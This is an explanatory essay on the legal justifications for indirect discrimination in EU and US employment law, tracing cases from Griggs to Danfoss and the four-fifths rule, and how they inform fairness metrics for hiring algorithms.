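# Legal justifications for indirect discrimination in EU and US employment law and their influence on algorithmic fairness

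## When unequal outcomes at work are lawful

Employment discrimination law in the European Union and the United States forbids employers to treat people worse because of a protected characteristic such as race, sex, religion, age or disability. This is called direct discrimination in the EU and disparate treatment in the US. The law also covers neutral rules and practices that put a protected group at a particular disadvantage, for example by shutting out far more people from that group than from another. If the employer cannot justify such a rule or practice, it is indirect discrimination in the EU. The US counterpart is disparate impact.

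Many rules with unequal effects are lawful because the employer can justify them, and courts have worked out since 1971 what counts as a good enough reason. From about 2008, computer scientists who wanted to check automated decisions for discrimination drew on these legal defences when they wrote formulas to tell an acceptable gap between groups from an unacceptable one.

The main American statute is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which is codified in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* (1964) and covers race, color, religion, sex and national origin. European law is spread over several directives, which each member state must write into its own law. The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/78/EC* (2000) covers religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation at work. Other directives cover sex and racial or ethnic origin.

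### Direct and indirect discrimination

A police force that rejects every woman who applies discriminates directly, and nobody needs statistics to see it. If the force instead rejects everyone shorter than 1.70 metres, its rule never mentions sex and applies to every applicant in the same way, but it excludes a large majority of women. This is indirect discrimination unless the force can justify the 1.70-metre minimum. *Law: Fairness and Discrimination*, a teaching text that draws on a 2023 paper by the computer scientist Hilde Weerts and colleagues, uses this height rule as its standard illustration.

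The rule's effect matters, not whether the chief of police wanted to keep women out, and that effect depends on who is subject to the rule and in what circumstances. *Indirect discrimination under Directives 2000/43 and 2000/78* (Tobler, 2022), a report for the European Commission, gives several workplace examples. A requirement to be clean-shaven disadvantages Sikh men. Requiring 20 years' experience disadvantages young people, and may also disadvantage women who interrupted their careers to look after children or elderly relatives. Requiring staff to attend a seminar abroad can disadvantage gay employees if it is held in a country where homosexuality is illegal.

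A neutrally worded rule can still count as direct discrimination. Tobler describes an employment benefit for married staff in a country where same-sex couples could not marry. Because no one in a same-sex partnership could meet the condition, the EU's Court of Justice did not accept marriage as an "apparently neutral" criterion and treated the case as direct discrimination. This classification can matter a great deal, since an employer has far fewer ways to defend direct discrimination than indirect.

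### Why the law lets some disparities stand

Some groups meet almost any useful hiring criterion more often than others. Experience, for example, varies with age, and physical strength varies with sex. If every gap between groups were unlawful, employers could require almost nothing of applicants, and both EU and US legislators avoided that result. Under the EU directive's preamble, employers need not recruit a person who is not "competent, capable and available" for the essential functions of the post, though they must still make reasonable accommodation for disabled people. Title VII allows employers to act on professionally developed ability tests, so long as they do not design, intend or use them to discriminate. It also does not require preferential treatment merely because a workforce does not mirror the population. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), which established disparate impact,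 the U.S. Supreme Court similarly said that employers may use tests but may not give them controlling force unless they are demonstrably a reasonable measure of job performance.

A ban on direct discrimination alone would be easy to evade, since a police force could replace "no women" with "nobody under 1.70 metres". Tobler therefore gives the European concept of indirect discrimination two functions. It makes the basic prohibition effective, and it exposes the underlying causes of disadvantage, such as stereotypes about who does which work. Allowing employers to justify rules with unequal effects is a compromise between these purposes and the need for competent staff. Such rules are suspect, and the employer has to give reasons for them.

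The legal scholar Sandra Fredman, whom Tobler quotes, objects to this compromise because employers can keep a barrier if they can justify it, which limits the concept's effect on entrenched inequality. Fredman would keep the defence but subject the employer's reasons to strict scrutiny. This seems right as far as it goes. How much the prohibition achieves depends on how closely judges examine the justification, and it achieves very little if they accept any plausible business reason.

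### Who has to prove what

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, divides a disparate impact case into three steps. First, the claimant must prove that a neutral practice has a substantial adverse effect on a protected group. This usually takes statistics, which the employer may criticise or answer with other statistics. Next, the employer must prove business necessity, the American defence, by showing that the practice is job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity. Even if the employer succeeds, the practice is unlawful if the claimant demonstrates a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another practice that would serve the employer's aim with a smaller gap between groups, and the employer refuses to adopt it.

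When Congress wrote this scheme into Title VII in 1991, it also required claimants to identify the particular practice that causes the disparity. They may challenge the decision process as a whole only if its elements are "not capable of separation for analysis". This exception could matter for software that combines dozens of facts about an applicant into a single number.

European courts follow much the same order but allocate the burdens slightly differently. The claimant must first establish facts from which a court may presume indirect discrimination. Statistics can help, but EU law does not require them, and Weerts and colleagues note that the Court of Justice hardly relies on them. The employer must then objectively justify the measure by showing that it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. A measure is necessary only if no alternative with less effect on the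 group, or none, would achieve the aim. In principle, then, a European employer must rule out less harmful alternatives, whereas in the US the claimant must identify one.

European law does not specify how large a gap between groups must be before an employer has to justify it. In the United States, the EEOC (1978) and other federal agencies set out a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, in the Uniform Guidelines, their joint guidance on employee selection. The agencies generally regard a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller gap can also count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers and could be due to chance. An employer who breaches the rule can still defend the selection criterion by justifying it. Under the Guidelines this normally means validation, which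 is evidence that a test or other criterion measures or predicts job performance. An employer who carries out a validation study should also look into suitable alternatives with less adverse impact.

The four-fifths rule may soon lose its official standing at the EEOC. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the commission planned to rescind its interpretive rules in the Guidelines and expected to take final action in November. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the proposal went to the White House for review. The Justice Department has told the commission that the Guidelines violate the Constitution. The order of proof does not depend on the Guidelines because it is set by statute.

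### Which defence answers which claim

In *Algorithmic discrimination*, the barrister Kelly-Lyth (2025) compares the European and American claims and the defence to each, as outlined below.

| What the employer did | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Treated someone worse because of a protected characteristic | **Claim:** direct discrimination. **Defence:** genuine and determining occupational requirement | **Claim:** disparate treatment. **Defence:** bona fide occupational qualification |
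| Applied a neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group | **Claim:** indirect discrimination. **Defence:** objective justification | **Claim:** disparate impact. **Defence:** business necessity |

People often confuse the defences because all of them seem to concern whether the job "requires" something. An occupational requirement excuses direct discrimination, but only in the narrow set of jobs where the protected characteristic itself matters, as when a theatre wants a woman to play a woman. An employer defending a neutral rule does not have to meet this test. The police force with the height rule has to justify the 1.70 metre minimum, but it does not have to prove that officers must be men. A force that openly rejects women cannot defend its policy by showing that it is efficient, because Title VII expressly bars business necessity as a defence to intentional discrimination.

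The American occupational exception covers religion, sex and national origin, but never race or color. In Europe, age is a special case because the directive lets member states allow even open differences in treatment by age if they serve a legitimate aim, such as an employment policy, by appropriate and necessary means. The claims in the table's top row are not exact equivalents. Kelly-Lyth points out that direct discrimination in Europe requires no intent and covers implicit bias, while disparate treatment in America requires intent or an explicit classification, and lawyers there dispute whether implicit bias can qualify.

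### Selection algorithms and fairness metrics

A selection algorithm is a procedure, nearly always a computer program, that helps an employer choose among applicants. It calculates a score for each applicant by combining facts such as their qualifications, years of experience, test answers or the words in their CV. A cut-off then turns scores into decisions. For example, the highest-scoring fifth of applicants might be interviewed and the rest rejected.

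In machine learning, a program derives the scoring formula from examples instead of a person writing it by hand. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, explains the method with a spam filter. People label many old messages as spam or not spam, and the computer finds the features that correlate with each label. These correlations form the model, which can then sort unlabelled messages. For hiring, the examples are past applicants or employees, and the label records what the employer wants to predict, called the target.

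Choosing a target is harder for employees than for spam, because a good employee could be one who sells the most or one who is never late. Zuiderveen Borgesius imagines a firm that picks punctuality. If people with an immigrant background are on average poorer and live further from work, traffic and unreliable public transport will make them late more often. A model trained to predict punctuality will then rate them lower, even where they outperform their colleagues at everything else. The training labels can also reflect past prejudice. In the 1980s, a British medical school built a program to sort applications based on its earlier admission decisions. The program disadvantaged women and people with an immigrant background, as the school's human selectors had apparently done.

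Amazon had a similar problem with a CV-sorting tool that it was developing in 2017 and says it never used. The tool penalised signs that an applicant was a woman, such as membership of a women's chess team. Weerts and colleagues see two possible sources for a pattern like this. Past hiring decisions may have been a poor measure of how good candidates were, or they may have been a reasonable measure in a world that had already discouraged women from technical careers. The two sources call for different remedies, but it is impossible to tell from the hiring data alone which one is responsible.

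A fairness metric is calculated from an algorithm's decisions to compare how groups fare. The four-fifths rule uses a very simple one, which divides the share of applicants selected in the group with the lower rate by the share selected in the group with the higher rate. Other metrics compare only people who are alike in some respect, or measure how often the algorithm is wrong about members of each group. Different metrics can give conflicting results for the same set of decisions, so choosing one means taking a view on which people ought to fare alike. As Weerts and colleagues tell computer scientists, no statute will give them a specific metric and threshold value.

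### An example: 200 applicants and a licence

An employer receives applications from 100 men and 100 women. Sixty of the men and 40 of the women hold a certain licence. The employer prefers licence holders and selects 50% of them and 10% of the other applicants.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a licence | 60 | 40 |
| Selected from these (50%) | 30 | 20 |
| Applicants without a licence | 40 | 60 |
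| Selected from these (10%) | 4 | 6 |
| All applicants | 100 | 100 |
| All selected | 34 | 26 |

The women's selection rate is 26% and the men's is 34%, a ratio of 0.76. This is below four fifths, so under the Uniform Guidelines it would generally count as evidence of adverse impact. A gap of eight people in a single round of hiring could be luck, but in this example the same rates recur every year. Among applicants with a licence, women and men have the same chance of selection, and the same is true among those without one. The whole gap arises because fewer of the women hold the licence. The gap would be the same if an algorithm had made the selection with the licence among its inputs and sex left out.

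The employer's likely defence, that rates are equal within each licence group, succeeds only if the employer can justify the licence requirement. The police force could likewise argue that a tall woman does as well as a tall man under its height rule, but it would still have to justify selecting applicants by height.

Whether an employer can justify requiring a lorry licence depends on the job. The employer has a strong case if the job is driving heavy lorries and the licence is the one that lorry drivers need, but almost no case if the job is in the accounts office and the manager just treats the licence as a sign of good character. Even the haulage firm has something to explain, because it hires some people who have no licence. Presumably they get one after they start, and a claimant would ask why the firm could not train more of its recruits the same way.

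## United States, 1971 to 2008: what an employer must prove

Until July 1965, the Duke Power Company openly confined Black workers at its generating plant in North Carolina to the Labor department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in the four departments that employed only white workers. When Title VII took effect that month, the company dropped this restriction but required a high school diploma from anyone who wanted to leave Labor. New recruits to the better-paid departments needed a diploma and also had to pass two aptitude tests. From September, existing staff without a diploma could transfer by passing the Wonderlic test of general intelligence and a test of mechanical comprehension. A vice president later testified that the company had expected these requirements to improve the overall quality of its workforce, but it had not seriously studied whether they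 did.

### Griggs: related to the job, or necessary for it?

Thirteen of the plant's 14 Black employees sued. The judgment in *Griggs*, as published by FindLaw, gives only rough figures for the effect of the requirements. In 1960, 34% of white men in North Carolina had completed high school, against 12% of Black men. The Supreme Court gave no pass rates for Duke Power's own candidates, but it cited an EEOC case about another employer, in which 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates passed a set of tests that included the two that Duke Power used.

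The appeals court had upheld the diploma and test requirements because it found no intent to discriminate and the company held white and Black workers to the same standards. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent. Duke Power had some evidence of good intentions, since it paid two thirds of the tuition for employees who went back to high school, but the Court held that good intentions did not justify a requirement with no demonstrated connection to the work, and Duke Power could not show one. White employees hired before the diploma rule were still performing satisfactorily in the better departments, and those without diplomas were being promoted roughly in proportion to their share of the white workforce.

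In his *Griggs* opinion, Chief Justice Burger described the employer's burden in several ways, some more demanding than others. He called business necessity the "touchstone", but in the next sentence he condemned practices that an employer cannot show "to be related to job performance", and later he asked only for "a manifest relationship to the employment in question". Many traits are related to doing a job well without being necessary for it. Both sides could therefore quote *Griggs* in the litigation of the next 36 years, much of which was about which standard Burger had meant.

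The ten unlicensed people the haulage firm hires each year could serve as the same kind of evidence in a lawsuit as Duke Power's white employees without diplomas. If they train on the job and then drive as well as everyone else, the firm will struggle to show that it needs to prefer licence holders.

### Albemarle: a study that proved too little

Unlike Duke Power, which had no evidence that its tests worked, the employer in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975) had a study to support its tests, but it still lost in the U.S. Supreme Court. Albemarle required applicants for the skilled jobs at its paper mill to score 18 on the Wonderlic and 100 on the Beta, a test of nonverbal intelligence. Four months before trial, it hired an industrial psychologist to show that the tests were job related. The psychologist spent half a day at the mill, designed a study and left plant officials to carry it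 out.

The officials tested 105 employees in ten groups of jobs. Two supervisors ranked the people in each group, and the psychologist then calculated how well the test scores agreed with the rankings, using the phi coefficient. This statistic measures the association between two yes-or-no classifications, such as "scored high on the test" and "ranked high by the supervisors". If *a* workers are high on both, *d* are low on both, *b* are high only on the test and *c* only in the ranking, then

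φ = (*ad* − *bc*) / √((*a*+*b*)(*c*+*d*)(*a*+*c*)(*b*+*d*)).

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no association and −1 means that the two classifications are exactly opposed.

The results were erratic. Beta scores correlated significantly with the rankings in only three of the eight lines of work where Albemarle used the tests. The Wonderlic came in two forms that were supposed to be interchangeable, but the correlation among six workers in the wood yard was −0.25 for one form and 1.00 for the other. Nobody had analysed which skills the various jobs needed, so a good result in one group could not support using the tests in another.

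The U.S. Supreme Court also had other objections to the study. Supervisors had to say which workers "did a better job", whatever job each was doing, and there was no way of knowing what criteria they used. Most of the jobs studied were senior, although Albemarle used the tests to select people for entry-level jobs. The Court accepted that an employer may test recruits for a higher job, but only if most of them will probably reach it within a reasonable time. The 105 people tested were experienced workers, and only four were Black, whereas applicants were younger, largely inexperienced and often not white.

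The objection to the supervisors' rankings applies equally to machine learning. When a model uses such rankings as labels, its predictions, even if they match the labels accurately, are no better evidence of ability than the rankings themselves.

*Albemarle* also introduced the search for alternatives into disparate impact law. Even if an employer proves that its tests are job related, the Court wrote, the claimant may show that another selection device would serve the employer's interest in "efficient and trustworthy workmanship" without a similar racial effect. The Court took this phrase from *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973), a case about intentional discrimination, and treated a good alternative as evidence that the employer was using its tests as a "pretext". The step was therefore first a way to catch employers acting in bad faith, but it has since come to cover employers who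 overlook a fairer test without any wish to discriminate. Specialists who had worked on Ford's apprentice tests, for example, told the EEOC that research had found video-based tests about as valid as paper ones, with less adverse impact, partly because they demand less reading.

### Dothard: a height rule with no evidence behind it

Alabama had a rule similar to the police force's 1.70-metre minimum. State law required prison guards to be at least 5 feet 2 inches tall and weigh at least 120 pounds. Dianne Rawlinson, a 22-year-old graduate who had studied correctional psychology, weighed less than the minimum. When the U.S. Supreme Court decided her case in 1977, it relied on national height and weight figures for adults aged 18 to 79.

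| Requirement | Women excluded | Men excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Height of at least 5 ft 2 in | 33.29% | 1.28% |
| Weight of at least 120 lb | 22.29% | 2.35% |
| Both together | 41.13% | less than 1% |

The last figure for men must be wrong, since two requirements together cannot exclude fewer people than either does alone. The Court noted the error in a footnote and put the true share between 2.35% and 3.63%, but the correction did not change the result.

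In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), Alabama argued that Rawlinson should have produced figures for people who had actually applied to be prison guards. The U.S. Supreme Court's majority disagreed, because people who know that they are too short or too light may never apply. Justice White, dissenting, doubted that a large share of the women seriously interested in guarding prisoners would fail the height and weight requirements, and thought that Rawlinson should have had to show that the requirements had distorted the pool of applicants. The majority's argument is stronger where an employer publishes its requirement, as Alabama did, because figures for applicants leave out the people whom the requirement deterred.

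Alabama argued that height and weight are related to strength, which guards need. It offered no evidence for this, and the Court replied that a state wanting strong guards can test their strength directly. Rawlinson won only in part, because the Court let Alabama keep a separate regulation that openly reserved some posts for men.

### The Uniform Guidelines

In 1978 the EEOC, the Civil Service Commission and the Departments of Labor and Justice agreed on one set of standards, the Uniform Guidelines. The guidelines do not bind courts as a statute does, although the Supreme Court had given "great deference" to earlier EEOC guidelines in *Griggs* and *Albemarle*.

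The four-fifths rule is easy to apply but somewhat arbitrary. In the licence example, the selection rates of 26% and 34% give a ratio of 0.76, so the employer fails the 0.8 threshold. If the agencies had written the rule for rejections, the employer would have passed, because it rejects 66% of the men and 74% of the women, a ratio of 0.89. The rule also ignores sample size. In a single year, with 100 men and 100 women, the gap is about 1.2 standard errors, which could easily be chance. Over three years of the same results, the gap is about 2.1 standard errors, just past the conventional 5% threshold.

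Once there is adverse impact, the employer normally has to validate the procedure that causes it. The Guidelines accept three kinds of evidence:

- **Criterion-related validity** is a statistical relationship between the selection procedure and some measure of performance in the job. The haulage firm could hire drivers with and without licences and compare their accident records a year later. Albemarle attempted a study of this kind.
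- **Content validity** means that the procedure is a representative sample of the work. Examples are a typing test for typists and a road test in a lorry for lorry drivers. An employer cannot use this method for traits that it has to infer, such as intelligence, leadership or common sense.
- **Construct validity** covers such traits. Suppose that the firm wants dispatchers who stay calm under pressure. It has to show that calmness matters for dispatching, that its questionnaire measures calmness, and that people who have more of it do the job better.

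The employer must first analyse what the job involves, except in some criterion-related studies. Nobody at Albemarle had done this. Syracuse University's *Notes on Albemarle Paper v. Moody and Washington v. Davis* pair the faults in that company's study with the sections of the Guidelines that now cover them, including one on cut-off scores. A cut-off should normally match what the employer expects of an acceptably proficient worker. An employer that ranks candidates from the top down, as many selection algorithms do, needs enough evidence to support the ranking if it has more adverse impact than a pass mark would.

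A significant correlation may not be enough either. With enough people in a study, even a very weak relationship becomes statistically significant, and the Guidelines call for close review of a procedure that combines a low correlation with a large adverse impact. They also define an unfair test. If one group characteristically scores lower than another without a matching difference in job performance, using the test may unfairly deny opportunities to the lower-scoring group. Employers should investigate this where it is technically feasible, which in practice means where they have enough people from each group. The agencies were comparing error across groups three decades before computer scientists took up the problem.

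### Teal: every barrier counts

Connecticut gave a written examination to employees who wanted to become permanent supervisors in its welfare department. According to counsel at the oral argument before the U.S. Supreme Court, 26 of the 48 Black candidates (54%) and 206 of the 259 white candidates (80%) passed, so the Black pass rate was 0.68 times the white pass rate. Connecticut then chose from those who had passed, promoting 11 of the original 48 Black candidates (22.9%) and 35 of the original 259 white candidates (13.5%).

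Four Black employees who had failed the examination sued, although each had been doing the job provisionally for almost two years. Connecticut replied that the "bottom line" of its promotion process favoured Black candidates. In 1982 the U.S. Supreme Court rejected this defence by five votes to four. Justice Brennan wrote that Title VII protects individuals, so promoting other people of the same race does not make up for shutting someone out with an unjustified test. Connecticut had to show that the examination measured skills that supervisors need.

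Justice Powell's dissent has some force, because the four claimants had no direct evidence that the test had wronged them personally. They proved discrimination with group figures, and Powell thought that Connecticut should be able to answer with group figures of its own. But the dissent would have let an employer keep a useless test as long as it offset the disparity later, which would not have helped the people who had failed. Connecticut offset the disparity at its second stage by promoting 42% of the Black candidates who had passed and 17% of the white ones. The Guidelines took a middle course. The agencies would not usually bring a case over one component if the whole process had no adverse impact, but individuals could still sue. An employer that checks only its final hires for disparities can therefore miss an unlawful screening test.

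### Watson and Wards Cove: the burden moves to the claimant

Many employers let managers decide whom to hire or promote instead of relying on tests or diplomas. Fort Worth Bank & Trust refused four times to promote Clara Watson, a Black employee, and each time its white supervisors used their own judgment without formal criteria. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), the Supreme Court held that claimants can also challenge subjective decisions for their disparate impact, because an employer could otherwise avoid *Griggs* by adding an interview to its test.

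This worried Justice O'Connor, who wrote the main opinion, because a supervisor's impressions are hard to validate, and an employer that cannot defend its choices might quietly hire by quota to keep its statistics in balance. She and three colleagues therefore proposed to make claims harder to prove. The eight participating justices split evenly on the proposal, so it became law only the following year, when a ninth justice provided the majority in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio*.

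The case came from salmon canneries in Alaska. Filipino and Alaska Native workers filled most of the unskilled jobs on the canning lines, while mostly white workers held the better-paid jobs elsewhere. The two groups slept in separate dormitories and ate in separate mess halls. The workers blamed nepotism, separate hiring channels and a lack of objective criteria, among other practices. In 1989 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against them on almost every point of law:

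- Comparing the two workforces proved nothing. The right comparison was between the people in the better jobs and the people in the labour market who were qualified for them.
- Claimants had to show which specific practice caused the disparity.
- The employer only had to produce evidence of a business justification. The claimant had to persuade the court that the justification failed.
- An alternative had to be equally effective in achieving the employer's goals, taking its cost into account.

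The Court also weakened the standard for justification. A practice only had to serve the employer's legitimate goals "in a significant way", and did not have to be essential or indispensable. In *From Wards Cove to Ricci*, Hart (2011) used a phrase from *Griggs* to describe the Court's own scepticism, perhaps even hostility, towards disparate impact as the "built-in headwinds" that now threatened progress towards equality at work.

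The first of these rulings seems sensible, since the number of cannery workers is irrelevant to the hiring of doctors, but its effect depends heavily on who counts as qualified. If a court in the licence case treats only licence holders as qualified, the pool is 60 men and 40 women, the firm selects half of each, and there is no disparity to justify. If everyone who applied counts, the ratio is 0.76 and the firm must defend its preference for licence holders. A court that assumes the licence is a real qualification when it chooses the pool therefore assumes what the employer was supposed to prove.

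### The Civil Rights Act of 1991

In 1990 Congress tried to reverse *Wards Cove* with a bill that defined business necessity as a significant relationship to successful job performance. President George H. W. Bush vetoed it, calling it a quota bill, and the Senate fell one vote short of overriding him. The 1991 compromise dropped the definition. According to the text reprinted in Open Casebook, one of the compromise's stated purposes was to codify "business necessity" and "job related" as the Supreme Court had used them in *Griggs* and its other decisions before *Wards Cove*.

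The new section 703(k) of Title VII sets out the three steps that courts still follow: disparate impact, business necessity and the less discriminatory alternative. At the second step, the employer must demonstrate that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". It can avoid this step by demonstrating that the practice does not cause the disparity.

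"Demonstrates" means meeting the burdens of both production and persuasion, so the employer again has to convince the court at the second step. Congress kept the *Wards Cove* rule that claimants must identify a particular practice, except where the elements of a decision-making process cannot be separated. It also barred employers from adjusting test scores, or using different cut-offs, by race or sex, which rules out the most obvious way of closing a gap between groups. The Act did not help the Alaskan cannery workers, because a clause that in practice applied only to their case exempted it.

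The Act does not define the standard itself. Congress sent courts back to the earlier cases, but in *Griggs* the Court had referred to both necessity and a manifest relationship, and in *New York City Transit Authority v. Beazer* (1979) it had found it enough that a rule against methadone users significantly served safety and efficiency. Section 703(k) requires the employer to show that a practice is "consistent with" business necessity, yet other parts of the section refer to a practice "required by" it. Congress also forbade courts to consult any legislative history on the subject except one short memorandum, which only repeats the stated purpose.

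The third step is no clearer. The Act defines an alternative practice by reference to the law "as it existed on June 4, 1989", the day before *Wards Cove* was decided. This seems to remove the requirement that an alternative be equally effective, but *Albemarle* had not specified how effective an alternative must be or how much more it might cost. The Act also does not specify when an employer has "refused" an alternative, including whether the claimant must have proposed it before going to court.

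### How strict is "necessity"? A running test and an old conviction

Two cases against the Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority (SEPTA) show how much it can matter what an employer must prove. SEPTA wanted fitter transit police and hired an exercise physiologist, who recommended that applicants run 1.5 miles in 12 minutes, which corresponds to an aerobic capacity of 42.5 millilitres of oxygen per kilogram per minute. The physiologist first chose 50 but lowered it because it would have excluded so many women. Even so, an average of only 12% of women passed in three rounds of hiring, compared with almost 60% of men.

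SEPTA had followed the Supreme Court's recommendation in *Dothard* by measuring the physical quality directly instead of inferring it from height, but the disparity was still enormous. In *Lanning v. SEPTA* (1999), the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, had to decide whether SEPTA could justify its cut-off on the ground that fitter officers are better officers. The majority said no. It reasoned that Congress had chosen *Griggs* over *Wards Cove*, so a cut-off with a disparate impact must measure the minimum qualifications necessary to do the job successfully. If "more is better" were a sufficient argument, an employer could set the cut-off as high as it liked. The claimants could also point to serving officers who had failed SEPTA's fitness tests and kept their jobs.

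The dissenting judge thought this far too strict for work on which public safety depends. Other courts had been more lenient in such cases. In *Spurlock v. United Airlines* (1972), the Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit upheld requirements of a college degree and 500 flight hours for flight officers, and held that the employer's burden lightens as the human and economic risks of hiring an unqualified person increase.

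The claimants in *Lanning* lost even under the strict standard. The trial judge found for SEPTA again, and in 2002 a divided Third Circuit agreed. In SEPTA's study, people who had passed the run met between 70% and 90% of the job standards, and those who had failed met between 5% and 20%. The majority added that most women could pass after moderate training and that it was reasonable to expect applicants to train. The study is strong evidence that the run predicted something relevant. It is less clear that 12 minutes was the true minimum, since officers who could not manage it were already doing the work.

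Douglas El's case was about risk rather than fitness. El drove disabled passengers for a SEPTA contractor, which fired him when it discovered that he had been convicted of second-degree murder. He had committed the crime in a gang fight 40 years earlier, when he was 15. SEPTA's rules barred anyone ever convicted of a violent crime, and El argued that this had a disparate impact on Black and Hispanic people.

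In *El v. SEPTA* (2007) the Third Circuit accepted that "minimum qualifications" did not quite fit a rule excluding people with convictions, because they may be perfectly able to drive. It instead required the policy to distinguish accurately between applicants who pose an unacceptable level of risk and those who do not. The judges had doubts about a lifetime ban. But SEPTA's experts testified that people with violent convictions remain more likely than others to offend, however long ago the crime was, and that disabled passengers are especially vulnerable. El produced no expert to contradict them and lost without a trial. The court said the result might have been different if El had offered evidence that the risk eventually falls to that of an ordinary person. The employer formally bears the burden of proof, but once it has a statistical study, the claimant needs the money and expertise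 to challenge it.

### Age: a reasonable factor is enough

The Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967, which protects workers aged 40 and over, has a weaker test. An employer may rely on a "reasonable factor other than age". In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), a Mississippi city had given proportionately larger pay rises to junior police officers. About 66% of officers under 40 received a rise of more than 10%, compared with 45% of those over 40. The Supreme Court held that older workers can bring disparate impact claims, but rejected this one. The officers had not identified a specific practice that caused the gap, as *Wards Cove* still required in age cases because Congress amended only Title VII in 1991. The Court also found it reasonable for the city to match what neighbouring forces paid junior officers, even if there might have been other ways to do so with less effect on older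 staff.

In *Meacham v. Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory* (2008), however, the Court held that the employer must persuade the judge or jury that the factor it used is reasonable. Managers had decided whom to lay off by scoring employees on performance, flexibility and critical skills, and adding points for years of service. Of the 31 people laid off, 30 were at least 40 years old. An expert for the employees found that the scores most closely tied to the outcome were the ones that left managers the most discretion. The Court acknowledged that its ruling would make such cases harder and more expensive to defend, but confirmed that the business necessity test does not apply in age cases. If the haulage firm preferred licence holders when it promoted its own staff, and the preference held back older workers instead of women, the firm would have to prove only that the preference was reasonable,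 even if training everyone would have worked as well.

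## Europe since 1981: legitimate aim and proportionality

Jeanette Jenkins worked as a machinist in a women's clothing factory in Harlow, England, for about 30 hours a week. Her employer, Kingsgate, paid her 10% less per hour than a man who did the same work for 40 hours. Before 1975 the company had paid men and women different rates, but part-timers earned the same hourly rate as full-timers of the same sex. In November 1975, shortly before Britain's Equal Pay Act came into force, it gave all full-timers the same rate and introduced a lower one for part-timers. The timing resembles that of Duke Power's new test requirements in July 1965, and Jenkins's lawyers cited *Griggs*.

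At the time, no European legislation defined indirect discrimination, but Article 119 of the treaty that founded the European Economic Community required equal pay for men and women. A British appeal tribunal asked the European Court of Justice whether the article prohibited paying part-timers a lower rate. When a national court refers a question like this, the Court interprets European law and the national court applies that interpretation to the facts. Many leading European judgments therefore set out a test without deciding whether the employer passed it.

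### From Jenkins to Bilka

In *Jenkins v Kingsgate* (1981), the employer said that paying part-timers a lower rate discouraged absenteeism, kept expensive machinery in use and encouraged productivity. The European Court of Justice accepted that an employer may pay part-timers less if it is trying to encourage full-time work on "economic grounds which may be objectively justified". But it also told the tribunal to consider the employer's intention, and concluded that the pay difference was unlawful only if it was "in reality merely an indirect way of reducing the level of pay" of a mostly female group. This could be read to mean that an employer needed no justification unless it intended to disadvantage women.

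When the case returned to Britain, the tribunal read the judgment more broadly. It held in *J P Jenkins v Kingsgate (Clothing Productions) Ltd* (1981) that where part-timers are wholly or mainly women, an employer cannot justify paying them less simply because they work part-time. The British government preferred the narrower reading, and argued in the next important case that Article 119 covered only intentional discrimination and that judges should not take the employer's place in choosing business policy. The *Opinion of Mr Advocate General Darmon* (1985), which advised the Court on how to decide that case, records the argument.

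That case came from Germany, where Karin Weber von Hartz was a sales assistant for the Bilka department stores from 1961 to 1976, full-time until October 1972. Bilka gave part-timers an occupational pension only if they had worked full-time for at least 15 years out of 20. Weber von Hartz had worked full-time for about 11, so she did not qualify. Bilka replied that women received 81.3% of its group's occupational pensions although they made up 72% of the staff. This argument resembles Connecticut's "bottom line" defence in *Teal* and has the same weakness, because women can receive most of the pensions and still be most of the people the full-time condition excludes. The question for the Court was whether a much smaller proportion of women than of men worked full-time.

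In *Bilka-Kaufhaus v Weber von Hartz* (1986), the European Court of Justice left intention out of the test. If excluding part-time workers from its occupational pension scheme affected far more women than men, Bilka had to justify the exclusion objectively. The measures had to "correspond to a real need on the part of the undertaking", be appropriate for achieving the employer's objective and be necessary to that end. Lawyers call the last two requirements proportionality.

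The Court left it to the German judges to apply this test. Bilka wanted to employ as few part-timers as possible because, it said, they usually refused to work in the late afternoon and on Saturdays. To prove a real need, it would have to show that its stores struggled to fill those shifts. The German court had assumed in its question that department stores did not generally need such a policy, but Bilka argued that labour had been scarce in retail before 1977. Old rosters and vacancy lists could have supported this argument.

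Bilka would then have to show that withholding a pension was an appropriate way to get the shifts filled. This is doubtful, since a pension decades away may do little to persuade a 25-year-old shop assistant to work full-time. The condition also excluded part-timers who were happy to work every Saturday.

Even if the condition did bring in more full-timers, it would be necessary only if no measure less harmful to women would have worked as well. Bilka could have paid extra for unpopular hours, or hired part-timers who agreed to work some Saturdays. Bilka would have needed evidence that such measures would fail.

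Weber von Hartz also wanted employers to count years of caring for a family as years of full-time work. The Court refused, because Article 119 did not oblige employers to design their pensions around family responsibilities. Employers therefore had to remove barriers they could not justify, but they did not have to make up for the circumstances that made women more likely to face them.

### Secret criteria and length of service

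The Danish manufacturer Danfoss paid everyone in a grade the same basic wage plus individual supplements. Employees knew what they earned but not how the company had calculated it. Their union could show only that women in the same grade earned on average 6.85% less than men. In *Danfoss* (1989), the Court held that if a pay system is completely opaque and women earn less than men on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate. According to a summary of *Danfoss* by Odbor kompatibility s právem ES, a Czech government department, the Court had earlier condemned an opaque recruitment system because national courts had no way to supervise it.

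The Court then said that Danfoss could reward training, or a willingness to work variable hours and in different places, if it showed that these mattered for an employee's specific tasks. But if ratings for the quality of work systematically favoured men, the Court reasoned, the employer must be applying the criterion wrongly, because it was inconceivable that women's work should be generally worse. The Court of Justice thus treated the gap itself as evidence that the ratings did not measure performance, whereas an American court following *Albemarle* would ask for evidence that they did.

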